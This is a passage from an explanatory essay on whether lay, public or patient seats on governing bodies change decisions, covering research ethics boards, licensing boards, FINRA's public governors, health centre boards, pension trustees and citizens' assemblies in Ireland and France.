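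Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members gave a nonscientific view of the protocol and consent form more than they represented the community. One lawyer described the role similarly in the 2009 report. This lawyer could not make sense of the medical side and concentrated on whether the form fairly described the study and its risks. A hospital's own lawyer could do that too, so if this is the main contribution of community members, it comes from their lack of scientific training and owes little to their independence.

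These recordings can show what members said, such as a community member's question about a consent form, but the published findings do not show whether the board required a change it would not otherwise have required.

### What boards report about their members

The other main studies rely on what people told researchers. Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 institutions between 2007 and 2009. Some boards had community members review whole protocols, while others had them read only the consent form. One chair said the board gave community members' opinions extra weight when deciding whether to postpone a study or ask for minor revisions: "If the consent form isn't clear, it'll get tabled." This is the closest any of these studies comes to evidence about decisions, but it is one chair's account, and that board included some doctors who treated vulnerable patients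 and were unusually interested in community representation.

*Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* (Allison, Abbott and Wichman, 2008) reports a survey answered by 25 nonscientist members. Nearly three-quarters thought their primary duty was to review the consent document, and two-thirds agreed that nonscientists represent community views. They also reported that they contributed actively to decisions and that other members listened to them, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*.

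Members elsewhere were less content. Klitzman's review of earlier research describes two studies, each covering 11 boards or institutions. Emily Anderson interviewed 16 members who were both nonscientists and unaffiliated. They were unsure whom they represented and wanted more respect from their colleagues. Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo surveyed 32 nonscientist or unaffiliated members, and 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists. This does not necessarily contradict the NIH survey, since someone who occasionally feels intimidated may still feel that colleagues usually listen.

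Recruitment may help explain why boards' community members often differ little from the professionals. Nicholls, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross Sectional Survey of Recruitment Practices, Supports, and Perceived Roles*, analysed 76 responses from people familiar with IRB recruitment. Boards most often found community members through referrals from existing members, and almost half of respondents had trouble recruiting unaffiliated ones. More than three-quarters said that nonscientist and unaffiliated members received no more training than other members.

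In Sengupta and Lo's sample, 72% of community members had advanced degrees. Community members at the institutions Klitzman studied included a malpractice lawyer, a retired research director and a former IRB administrator who now worked for a company whose protocols the same board reviewed. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining a Louisiana hospital's board as a community member after more than 50 years as a research scientist and 25 years on other IRBs. Butcher had once submitted proposals to that board, and joined after talking to its head, who was also Butcher's doctor. Someone with this background can be a very capable reviewer but does not bring a view that the scientists lack. An IRB can fill its community seat with someone who thinks like its other members, much as Norwegian shareholders could choose like-minded women.

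Respondents to the survey by Nicholls and colleagues commonly saw the community member's role as giving an independent voice from the participant's perspective, especially on consent. That is a more ambitious role than Lidz and colleagues observed. The respondents all belonged to AAHRPP, an accreditation association whose *Element II.1.A* requires boards to have a member who represents the general perspective of participants. They may have been describing what the standard requires rather than what happens in meetings.

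### The missing study of decisions

Lidz, Candilis and their colleagues measured board discussions, and the other studies recorded perceptions, but none measured the boards' decisions. No published study seems to have linked the share of lay members on a board to how often it approves research or what changes it requires.

Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, found 38 studies from around the world on who sits on these boards and what expertise they have. Almost all used surveys, interviews or mixed methods that included them. The researchers treat it as established in their introduction that members' identity and expertise influence a board's decisions, but they acknowledge that few studies have examined this effect.

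Some indirect evidence suggests that community members could affect a board's decisions. Tumilty and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated the risks of typical research as higher than federal regulations would. A board with several ordinary members of the public might therefore ask for more safeguards, though a retired research director probably would not.

The records needed for a direct test probably exist. *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* compared 159 proposals that one board approved with 56 that it did not, on features such as the type of review, the use of vulnerable subjects and the researcher's training. With attendance lists as well, a researcher could compare meetings a community member attended with those the member missed, much as Schwartz-Ziv did with Israeli company boards. Researchers could also have used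 multi-centre studies. Around 2010, several American IRBs usually reviewed the same study, so researchers could have compared what boards with different members required of an identical protocol.

Such a test would need far more decisions than Lidz's team recorded in 20 meetings, which covered 104 studies. In the Thai committee's records, 23% of clinical studies drew comments about confidentiality or privacy. If a community member's presence raised that to 33%, a researcher would need about 310 studies reviewed with the member present and another 310 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

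### A third of the seats in England

A larger lay share might overcome the weakness of a single vote. *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research* compares the rules in four countries around 2010. The United States and Canada required at least one lay member, Finland required at least two, and England required laypeople to make up a third of the committee. An English committee of ten would have needed four lay members. Under the American voting rule, those four could block a study with one ally, whereas a lone community member would need four allies.

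Two American advisory bodies, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission and the Institute of Medicine, recommended a public share of at least 25%, according to the National Academies. *Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* suggests 25% for laypeople and another 25% for community members, so that scientists would not intimidate them. On a twelve-member board using the American voting rule, these six members could block any study if they voted together.

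British studies suggest that giving lay members more seats does not clarify their role or end the influence of doctors. For *Medical Dominance within Research Ethics Committees*, Humphreys, Thomas and Martin interviewed ten lay and ten expert members of committees that reviewed only phase I trials, which test treatments on healthy volunteers. Humphreys had chosen these committees for *The Work of Phase I Ethics Committees* (2013), expecting their narrow job to make the lay and expert roles especially distinct, but members were still unclear about the roles. In another British study, described by Tumilty and colleagues, some members could not say whether they counted as expert or lay.

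These studies also recorded perceptions, and committees for phase I trials may be more medical than most. Lay members might still lead English committees to demand more changes than American ones, but simply comparing the two countries could not establish this because their committees differ in many other ways.

### A seat without a settled purpose

Solomon (2016), in *Too Many Rationales, Not Enough Reason*, argues that nobody has settled why institutional review boards (IRBs) should have lay members, although every major American commission on IRBs has recommended adding more. Unless a board knows what lay members can contribute that others can't, it has little guidance on whom to recruit, how to train them or how many it needs. Solomon accepts that some lay members already make a distinctive contribution, but thinks the boards do nothing deliberate to bring this about. She looks to the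 history of the rules for purposes that could justify having lay members, and argues that these must be identified before anyone can make a case for adding more.

Suppose a hospital wants to test a diabetes drug in a poor neighbourhood. A good lay reader would notice that the consent form is too hard to understand. Someone with no ties to the hospital could object that the study mainly serves the hospital's finances. A person who had taken part in an earlier trial would know that ten unpaid clinic visits are more than most people can manage, and a neighbourhood leader might ask whether residents could afford the drug afterwards. A single community member, such as a retired lawyer, is unlikely to do all of this well, and a board that hasn't decided which of these roles the member should fill can't tell whether they are doing the job.

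Several writers have proposed a purpose for community members, some before Solomon's article appeared. Edgar and Rothman explain the case for independence in *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond*. Most IRB members work at the institution that wants the research money, and they have to keep working with any colleague whose study they reject. Many are also researchers, so any strict standard they set will later apply to their own studies. This reasoning is plausible, but in the records of 215 decisions described above, the board turned down its own institution's researchers significantly more often than outsiders. That is only one board, and the insiders may have submitted weaker proposals.

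Klitzman suggests that boards should have both outsiders and nonscientists, rather than expect one person to fill both roles. Outsiders have no stake in the institution's research, and nonscientists can judge whether a form is clear. Bruce Gordon, who chairs an IRB in Nebraska, thinks community members should not specialise at all. In *Nurture input from community members*, Gordon complains that boards push them into reading consent forms and lose their views on the rest of the study. In Relias Media's *Nurses can add ethical focus to IRB deliberations*, Larson, who supports adding nurses, says that lay members are wonderful but "really can't say a lot", and that boards need patient advocates who understand the biology.

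In *Democratic Deliberation and the Ethical Review of Human Subjects Research*, Persad proposes giving IRB seats to people who have taken part in research. IRBs exist to protect participants, yet the rules do not assign any member to represent them. Elsewhere in health care, boards often reserve seats for the people they serve. One objection is that a participant on the board might only make its decisions look more acceptable. Persad replies partly that people deserve a say in what others do to them, which is a reason to include a participant even if it changes no decisions.

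Persad also answers the objection that boards could survey participants instead of giving them seats, comparing this to admitting a new state to the US and giving it opinion polls in place of senators. The other senators could ignore the polls, and no poll could anticipate every small question. A participant with a seat can ask about a problem as soon as it arises. Persad gives more weight to the worry that further membership rules would make it harder for boards to reach a quorum, and suggests that regulators might encourage boards to include participants without requiring it, or let advocates fill the role.

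A clear role may also help members speak. Tumilty and colleagues describe a comparison between nonscientists on ethics boards and members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers on behalf of a particular community. The nonscientists thought they lacked expertise, while the advisory members saw themselves as experts on their community. The two groups may have attracted different people, so the role itself might not explain the difference.

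Some communities have set up their own review boards. The Navajo Nation has one to protect its people from research that would not directly help them, according to *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research*. A citizens' organisation that oversees research around a former nuclear weapons plant in Fernald, Ohio, gives researchers access to its records only if the community will gain something concrete. These boards apply a stricter test than an ordinary IRB, but the community wrote the test and controls the whole board, so they are weak evidence of what one or two reserved seats could do. Persad's proposal is closer to an ordinary quota, but Tumilty and colleagues found no studies of what happens when boards include the perspectives of research participants.

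## Public members on professional, financial and health boards

The community member of an American research ethics board usually has about one vote in ten and rarely decides anything alone. Other American bodies give outsiders or beneficiaries a much larger share of the seats. Public governors outnumber industry governors on the board that regulates stockbrokers, and patients must hold a majority on the boards of federally funded health centres. If too few votes were the main limit on community members' influence, these public governors and patients should have much more influence.

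### Licensing boards

State licensing boards decide who may work in occupations such as dentistry and hairdressing, and discipline people who break the rules. By law, active licence holders must have a majority of the votes on about 85% of the more than 1,700 boards nationwide, according to the Cato Institute's *Case against State Occupational Licensing Boards*. Some cosmetology boards also reserve seats for owners of beauty schools, who earn tuition from the training the state requires.

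Licence holders gain when they have fewer competitors. In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) describes the usual complaint that licensing tends to raise prices and shut out willing workers, with little certain improvement in quality.

The Supreme Court considered this conflict of interest in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). The board had six practising dentists, elected by other dentists, a dental hygienist and one consumer member. Dentists had complained to the board about salons and kiosks that whitened teeth, mostly because of their low prices. The board put a dentist in charge of an investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. The board then sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop.

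Antitrust law normally forbids competitors to band together against a rival, but it often exempts state agencies. The Supreme Court held that a board cannot claim the exemption if a "controlling number" of its members are active in the occupation it regulates, unless the state actively supervises the board. The majority reasoned that practitioners may confuse their own interests with the public's even when they act in good faith. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether a controlling number had to be a majority, or whether a smaller bloc that usually got its way would count.

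The ruling did not require states to add public members, because they could also comply by supervising their boards more closely. Very few states changed their boards or their supervision of them, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (2022).

There is little evidence on whether public members change what licensing boards do. *A Cosmetology Board Capture Index* (2020), from CSEL, a research centre at Arizona State University, ranks boards by how far the industry dominates them. In the eight states with the most captured boards, meeting the requirements for a cosmetology licence takes 50 calendar days longer than the national average. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank, reports about 340 days of training where people with a financial interest dominate boards least, and 435 where they dominate completely.

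These comparisons cannot show that public members shorten training. A state with a powerful beauty industry may end up with both an industry-run board and long training requirements, and legislatures often set the requirements themselves. Only three states (Arizona, Arkansas and California) had a public majority on their cosmetology boards when CSEL compiled its index, which leaves little to compare. Arizona got its majority through a 2020 reform, so comparing how its rules and those of similar states changed afterwards would be more informative.

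A public seat also has no effect while it is empty. Wisconsin has required public members since 1975, but its boards routinely break that law, according to the Badger Institute's *Wisconsin licensing boards are routinely in violation of law requiring public representation*. Public members who attend may defer to the professionals. The Platte Institute's *Arizona law avoids regulatory capture of job licensing laws* asks how many questions a layperson would raise in a room full of practitioners, especially in a field like medicine, and supports public majorities partly for that reason.

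ARPL's *Role of the Boards*, from a coalition of professional associations, objects that proposals for more public seats would remove experts instead of enlarging the boards, and that the remaining members could miss details that matter for safety. This objection is stronger for judging whether an operation was negligent, which requires surgeons, than for deciding how many competitors surgeons should face, where they have no special claim to decide.

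### FINRA's public governors

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. Some proposals for overseeing AI developers use FINRA as a model.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), accepted a non-industry majority on its board after a price-fixing scandal in the 1990s. Dealers on Nasdaq, the market NASD then owned, quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. They avoided odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more instead of 12.5. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares would lose an extra $125. According to Stoltmann and Edwards in *FINRA Governance Review*, NASD knew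 the facts for a substantial time and did nothing to protect the public. In August 1996 the SEC found that dealers had exercised undue influence over NASD and imposed 14 requirements, including substantial independent representation on its board.

FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* still requires more public governors than industry governors, but the chief executive counts as neither, so public governors can outnumber industry governors without holding a majority of the board. A recent FINRA news release describes a board of 22 with 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive, which adds up to 23. By August 2026, FINRA listed 11 public governors, one more than the number of industry governors and half of the whole board.

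| Board | Public | Industry | Chief executive | Public share of all seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 54% |
| August 2026 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Smallest board under the November 2026 proposal | 5 | 7 | 1 | 38% |
| Largest board under the November 2026 proposal | 9 | 10 | 1 | 45% |

If every governor on the August 2026 board votes, the public governors need at least one vote from the chief executive or an industry governor to pass anything. The industry governors need two more votes, which could come from the chief executive and one public governor.

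It therefore matters who counts as public. FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* class people as industry governors for a year after they stop working for a broker. After that, they can hold a public seat if they have no "material business relationship" (a term the by-laws don't define) with a broker or a self-regulatory organisation. The public governors in August 2026 included a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. Four others had held senior posts at government financial regulators, and one was the general counsel of the Texas teachers' pension fund, a large investor. FINRA listed none of the 11 public governors as working for a group that campaigns for small investors.

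FINRA's board appoints its own public governors from candidates picked by its nominating committee, while brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors. Public governors need only make up half of the governors on that committee, so one who sides with the industry could tip its choices, as Stoltmann and Edwards point out. When FINRA was created in 2007, the Massachusetts securities regulator proposed letting investors' organisations choose the public governors instead.

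Stoltmann and Edwards raised concerns about 5 of FINRA's 13 public governors in 2017, and about one who had recently left. The chairman, William Heyman, was the chief investment officer of the insurer Travelers. He had joined NASD's board as an industry governor, and NASD later reclassified him, first as "non-industry" and then as public, although his employer had not changed. Another public governor was co-chief executive of Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund. FINRA's own rules would have barred her from serving as a public arbitrator in disputes between investors and brokers because she worked for a hedge fund.

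Such ties don't always favour brokers. A hedge fund pays brokers to trade, so it may want lower fees. But some fund managers rely on brokers to sell their products, which gives them a reason to oppose stricter rules on sales advice. Stoltmann and Edwards had interests of their own, since they belonged to an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, and they wanted that association to help nominate public governors. FINRA responded that every governor must be unbiased and vote for the good of investors, the industry and the market, according to Padalka's *Finra Considers Claims of Public Governors Conflicts*. On that view, public governors are there to contribute varied expertise rather than to advocate for investors.

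The report documents governors' connections, but neither it nor any published study seems to show how the public majority affected FINRA's rules or penalties. Comparing NASD before and after 1996 would not isolate the majority's effect, because the SEC imposed other requirements at the same time. NASD also sold Nasdaq in 2006, which removed one of its main conflicts of interest. The board may have little effect on individual penalties, because FINRA's professional staff control enforcement decisions.

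On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. The industry could also hold majorities on the nominations and regulatory policy committees, though the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that the change would bring in more industry expertise, and that the sale of Nasdaq and the SEC's supervision make a public majority less necessary.

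Public governors still outnumbered industry governors when FINRA made this request, so they evidently did not use their numbers to stop it. They may have found the arguments persuasive. The chair at the time, Scott Curtis, was an industry governor and an executive at the brokerage Raymond James, and the board had re-elected him in July (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*). But the by-laws give the chair no formal power beyond presiding over meetings.

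### Health centres with patient majorities

Federally qualified health centres receive federal grants and treat mostly low-income patients, many of them without insurance. At least 51% of each centre's board must be its patients, termed "consumers" in the rules. HRSA, the agency that funds the centres, also bars any outside organisation, such as a local hospital, from choosing the chair or most of the board's members.

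The patient quota on health centre boards does not require those patients to resemble the others the centre serves. A lawyer who uses the clinic counts towards the quota as much as an uninsured farm worker does. Wright (2013), in *Who governs federally qualified health centers?*, used four years of federal data to sort board members into non-patients, patients who differed from the centre's typical patient, and patients who resembled one. Only a minority of members were in the last group. Interviews with 30 board members confirmed large social and economic gaps between the patients on boards and the patients the centres served.

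In *Do patients have a voice?*, Wright found that the more typical patients were also significantly less likely than other members to chair the board or sit on its executive committee, the smaller group of leaders that helps set the agenda. Similarly, in the early years of West Bengal's quota, women gained a third of council seats but few became chiefs.

In *When patients govern*, Wright and Ricketts then tested whether centres with more patients on their boards provided more unpaid care relative to their federal grants. The patient share of the board did not predict how much unpaid care a centre provided, but the share of its patients who were uninsured did. Patients on the executive committee had a small effect.

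Wright's *Consumer governance and the provision of enabling services* looked at services that help people reach and use care, such as transport and interpreting. Having patients on the executive committee had a small effect on which of these services a centre offered, but patients' share of seats on the committee or the board did not affect how much the centre provided. Committee seats could plausibly matter more than board seats, though small effects across several outcomes could also arise by chance.

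Because these studies compare boards that all had to meet the same 51% rule, they can show whether a board with 80% patients differs from one with 55%, but not what would happen if patients lost their majority. A board with 55% may already have all the benefit if that benefit comes from the first few patient votes above half.

*Consumer Governance May Harm Health Center Financial Performance* (Wright, 2013) links having more patients on the board to weaker finances. The studies of unpaid care and enabling services found little evidence that this was because the centres spent more on care. Weak finances might also lead to more patients on the board, if struggling centres find it harder to recruit bankers and accountants and fill those seats with patients instead.

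Wright and Martin (2014), in *Mission, Margin, and the Role of Consumer Governance in Decision-Making*, used interviews to examine how centres balance serving patients against staying solvent. Interviewees praised patient members for telling the board about the quality of services and the community's needs, but criticised them for lacking professional skills and objectivity. The executive directors and their staff appeared to have more influence than the board. A part-time board that depends on its managers for information may mostly choose between options that the managers have prepared, whoever holds the majority.

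### Pension trustees

The boards of American public pension funds provide better evidence that the allocation of seats changes decisions, in this case for the worse. These boards invest the retirement savings of teachers, police officers and other public employees. State laws and fund charters divide the seats among government officials, plan members and the general public. Some officials sit ex officio, meaning the seat comes with their job, as it might for a state treasurer. Officials appoint some of the other trustees, and plan members elect the rest.

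Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2016), in *Political Representation and Governance*, studied these boards' investments in private equity, which here includes venture capital, company buyouts and real estate funds. The data cover 210 pension funds and more than 13,000 investments made between 1990 and 2011, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Why Politics Has No Place on Pension Boards*. Private equity suits this kind of study because each investment has a clear starting date, so researchers can match it to the trustees on the board that year. Results also vary widely between fund managers, so a poor choice is costly.

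The main measure was the internal rate of return, roughly the annual return on the money invested, after fees. Each row below gives the estimated effect of having one more trustee of that type on a board of ten.

| Type of trustee | Change in annual return for each extra tenth of the board | Does a lack of financial expertise explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Official appointed by another official | −0.9 percentage points | No |
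| Official who sits ex officio | −0.5 points | No |
| Plan member elected by other members | −0.2 to −0.4 points | Mostly or entirely |

These are large differences. An investment of $100 million grows to $259 million over ten years at 10% a year, but to only $239 million at 9.1%. The abstract of the published 2018 version of *Political Representation and Governance* reports the same pattern, with officials doing worst and boards dominated by elected plan members underperforming by less.

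Boards with more officials put more money into real estate and into funds of funds, which invest in other funds and add a layer of fees. These investments accounted for 20 to 30% of their lower returns. They also favoured funds in their own state and funds whose managers had short track records and few other investors, which accounted for another 20 to 30%. Elected plan members had some of the same habits, including favouring local funds.

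Andonov and colleagues considered three explanations: officials might know too little about finance, invest to win political support, or invest for personal gain. Officials scored moderately well on financial expertise, so ignorance doesn't fit. Their preference for local funds suggests political motives. Campaign donations from the finance industry to officials on the boards were also associated with lower returns and explained part of the gap. In an extreme case, Paul Silvester, a Connecticut state treasurer with an MBA and a background in investment banking, took bribes to steer pension money to certain private equity funds. One of them received $27.5 million in 1998 and returned about eight cents on the dollar.

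Nobody assigned these seats at random, but poor returns are unlikely to have determined who got them, because most of the rules are much older than the investments. California's county pension boards, for example, follow a 1937 law, and the Texas teachers' fund has had its present structure since 1974. The results also held when Andonov and colleagues compared funds within the same state and when they left out boards whose structure had changed. Funds with different boards may still differ in other ways, such as how much they pay their investment staff. The study also covers only one part of the funds' portfolios, so it does not show that the funds did worse overall.

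An official might accept lower returns in exchange for local jobs, so lower returns are not always a sign of bad judgement. But pension funds exist to pay for retirement, and plan members or taxpayers have to cover any shortfall. The elected plan members are the closest these boards have to a stakeholder quota, and they had good reason to want high returns. Their lower returns came mostly from inexperience. Training or better advice might fix that, but would do little to improve the choices of the officials, who already knew enough to choose better.

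## Citizens' assemblies

Members of a citizens' assembly, like elected plan members on pension boards, usually lack experience, but organisers brief them first. Organisers choose the members by lot and bring in experts. The members discuss a question in small groups, often over several weekends, and then vote on recommendations. Most assemblies can only advise a government or parliament, so an assembly may reach a different decision without that decision taking effect.

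Quotas on an assembly cover every seat instead of a few reserved ones. A 40-person assembly might need 19 to 21 women, for example, with similar ranges for age, region and education.

### How organisers choose the members

Organisers usually begin by inviting thousands of people at random. Typically only 2 to 5% accept (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*). If 10,000 people receive letters and 3% accept, there are 300 volunteers for perhaps 100 seats. Graduates are more likely to volunteer, so a simple lottery among the 300 would seat too many of them. Quotas correct this, but they usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of a seat.

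Quotas can make it impossible to give every volunteer an equal chance of selection. Suppose 12 people volunteer for a two-person panel that must have one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Nine of the volunteers are women with degrees. The other three are a man without a degree, a woman without one and a man with one. An equal chance would be one in six. But a woman with a degree can serve only alongside the man without one, so giving all nine of these women that chance would require him to serve nine-sixths of the time.

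Two kinds of panel still meet the quotas. One pairs a female graduate with the male non-graduate, and the other pairs the female non-graduate with the male graduate. An organiser could toss a coin between them. Flanigan and colleagues instead designed an algorithm, LEXIMIN, that maximises the selection chance of the volunteer least likely to be picked. Here it would choose the first kind of panel nine times in ten.

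| Volunteers | Chance of selection with a coin toss | Chance with LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Nine women with degrees | 5.6% each | 10% each |
| One man without a degree | 50% | 90% |
| One woman without a degree | 50% | 10% |
| One man with a degree | 50% | 10% |

A real assembly has far too many valid panels to list, so the algorithm builds up a collection of them:

1. It finds a few panels that meet every quota.
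2. It works out how often to use each one so that the volunteer with the lowest chance does as well as possible, then the volunteer with the second-lowest chance, and so on.
3. It searches for another valid panel that would make the chances fairer, adds it to the collection and repeats the second step.
4. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel at random, using the chances it has worked out.

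Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten real assemblies to compare LEXIMIN with an older method that filled seats one at a time. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal lottery would have given each a 6.4% chance. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03% chance under the older method and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. These figures measure volunteers' chances of selection, not whether a fairer lottery changes what an assembly recommends.

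LEXIMIN also gives people a reason to lie. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that it raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones, so a volunteer with a rare combination of traits may be almost certain of a seat. If the male graduate in the example claimed to have no degree, his chance would rise from 10% to 50%, and the woman without a degree would have no chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the draw as random as the quotas allow instead of trying to equalise chances.

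An assembly can meet its quotas and still not be representative of the population. It can have the right number of women and young people but hardly any young women, as Flanigan and others point out in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020). Members also drop out, and Assos, Baharav and colleagues study how to choose their replacements in *Alternates, Assemble!* (2025).

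### Whether assemblies decide differently

The broadest comparison between assemblies and governments concerns climate policy. *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation* (Lage, Thema and colleagues, 2023) compares proposals from national climate assemblies in eight European countries with the national energy and climate plans that the European Union requires from each government. Policies meant to reduce consumption or production, such as a tax on frequent flyers or limits on new building, made up 40% of the assemblies' 596 proposals but only 8% of the 812 policies in the governments' plans. For these policies, assemblies were also about three times as likely as governments to choose regulation.

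The gap is large and appeared in all eight countries, but the documents had different purposes. Governments had to follow a template with chapters on subjects like energy efficiency and renewable energy, but none on consuming less. They also had to report existing policies, while most assemblies could propose whatever they liked. The assemblies also varied widely, from 13% of proposals in Denmark to 63% in Luxembourg.

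Lage and colleagues suggest that assembly members may be freer to propose unpopular measures because they don't need re-election and face less lobbying. They may also be less aware of side effects. Average support for the assemblies' consumption measures was 93%, but this overstates support because the researchers left out proposals that failed to win a majority, and some assemblies worked by consensus.

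Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, allows a closer comparison because it put citizens and politicians on the same body. Its members were 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. If all the citizens and politicians voted, politicians voting together needed the support of only 17 citizens for a majority.

In *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum*, Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2019) found little sign that the politicians dominated. The politicians held a third of the seats and made 39% of the contributions at the discussion tables, about a quarter more per member than the citizens. Citizens agreed in only 14% of their survey responses that some participants tended to dominate. In a smaller British experiment in 2015, however, citizens who sat with politicians were more likely to complain of domination than those in a citizens-only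 assembly.

The Irish politicians generally favoured constitutional change more than the citizens did, except on the electoral system, perhaps because they could have lost their seats under a new one. During the sessions on that subject, 25% of members who had supported reform turned against it, and 18% of opponents came to support it. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the politicians seem to have affected the outcome on this issue alone. That is plausible, but there was no parallel convention without politicians for comparison, and the statistical evidence is only marginally significant. Farrell and Suiter were also not detached observers, since they had campaigned for a citizens' assembly and advised the convention.

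### What the quotas contribute

An assembly differs from a parliament in many ways besides its quotas. Members hear from experts, talk in small groups with a trained facilitator, spend whole weekends on one question and often vote in secret. Any of these practices could explain why an assembly's recommendations differ from government policy.

The Irish surveys suggest that the meetings themselves can have a large effect on members' views. Of the members who opposed a proposal at the start of a weekend, 30% supported it by the end. Their backgrounds had not changed, so the quotas cannot explain the change in their views.

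Discussion among members could change an assembly's vote more than quotas do. Suppose an assembly has 100 members, and 70% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates support a proposal. If quotas reduce the number of graduates from 60 to 30, support falls from 62 to 56 members. If discussion then persuades 30% of opponents and no supporters change their minds, support rises to about 69. In this example, quotas change the vote by six members and discussion changes it by about thirteen. Quotas would matter more if the groups disagreed more, or if the new members changed what others heard during the discussion.

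To isolate the effect of quotas, researchers could give two assemblies the same briefings and choose the members of only one by quota. They could also compare how opinions changed at different discussion tables within one assembly. The Irish organisers moved members between tables each weekend, so some tables probably had more women or older people than others, largely by chance. This comparison would show whether a table's composition affected its members' views, but it would not show what a different assembly would have recommended.

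A common objection to assemblies is that quotas cannot remove self-selection. A retired teacher who worries about the climate is more likely to give up several weekends for a climate assembly than one who doesn't, yet either would count equally towards a quota for age and education. One remedy is to add a quota for opinions on the subject. The problem may be smaller than it seems. Lage and colleagues cite a survey which found that the members of France's climate convention broadly resembled the public in their attitudes to climate change. Most of the public also supported most of the convention's proposals, although people distrusted the convention itself.

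Recruiters can also break the rules. Courant's *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* reports that during Ireland's next assembly, a polling company employee recruited seven replacement members by telephone through friends and family. The seven had attended one session when the organisers dismissed them.

### From assembly to referendum in Ireland

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so its politicians have good reason to find out first what voters might accept. Voters have approved three of the six referendums that followed work by the convention or a later assembly. They legalised same-sex marriage in 2015, and in 2018 they ended the ban on abortion and removed the offence of blasphemy from the constitution. In 2015 they also rejected the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents from 35 to 21, and in 2024 they rejected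 two changes on families and care.

Ireland's abortion referendum is the best-known success. Many politicians feared losing votes if they took a position, so in 2016 the government gave the question to an assembly of 99 citizens chosen at random and chaired by a judge. After five weekends, 64% of members voted to allow abortion without requiring a reason such as rape or a risk to health. The prime minister, Leo Varadkar, at first doubted that the public would go that far. A parliamentary committee broadly endorsed the assembly's proposals, and the government set out the law it would pass if voters lifted the ban. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to lift it.

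The similar percentages do not show that the assembly changed the result. Opinion polls had already found a majority for legal abortion, though mostly under conditions, so a referendum might have passed without an assembly, perhaps with a narrower law to follow. Courant reports that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes, but they may have differed from other voters in ways that also affected their views. The assembly more plausibly influenced the scope of the reform, because its members backed a broader law than leading politicians expected, and parliament took up their plan.

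The 2024 referendums followed an assembly on gender equality, whose 99 members made 45 recommendations in June 2021. One was to replace the constitution's reference to a woman's duties in the home with an obligation on the state to support care in the home and in the wider community. The government proposed a weaker text, under which the state would only "strive to support" care within families. A second amendment would have extended constitutional protection to families based on "durable relationships" other than marriage.

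About 67% of voters rejected the family amendment. The care amendment lost by 73.9% to 26.1%, the highest No vote in any Irish referendum, according to *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family* (McMorrow, 2024). VOA reported that Mary Lou McDonald, leader of the opposition party Sinn Féin, complained that there was little point in having an assembly if the government ignored it.

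Voters never saw the wording of the assembly's proposal on care, so the care vote was not a clear rejection of it. In *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, Glennon (2024) points out that the government also had no detailed plan for what either amendment would change, whereas in 2018 voters knew what law would follow. *"No" in referendums on gender equality* cites the political scientist Jane Suiter, who adds that the pandemic had forced the assembly to meet online, where it attracted little attention. These explanations are reasonable, but two defeats on the same day cannot show which mattered most.

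A more recent Irish assembly, on drug use, has so far had its clearest effect on parliament's agenda. Parliament set up a committee to consider the assembly's 2024 report, and in June 2026 the committee backed decriminalising drug possession for personal use (Hosford, 2026, *Oireachtas committee backs decriminalisation of drugs for personal use*). The recommendation does not itself change the law.

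### France's two conventions

In 2019 France asked 150 people chosen by lot how to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They made 149 proposals, and counts of how many the government adopted vary widely. President Emmanuel Macron accepted all but three in June 2020, but in 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up only about a tenth. Lage and colleagues cite a source according to which most were already in force or planned.

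The ban on short domestic flights shows why the counts can differ so much. The convention wanted to end flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but parliament's 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. Oeko-Institut's *EU citizen assemblies call for more sufficiency in climate action plans* quotes one of Lage's co-authors crediting the convention with the ban. The ban would be included in a count of proposals that led to a law, but not in a count of proposals adopted unchanged.

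An adoption rate also gives a small change the same weight as a large one. If a government adopts 90 minor proposals and rejects the ten that would cut emissions most, its adoption rate is 90%. Even a careful count includes measures the government would have adopted anyway.

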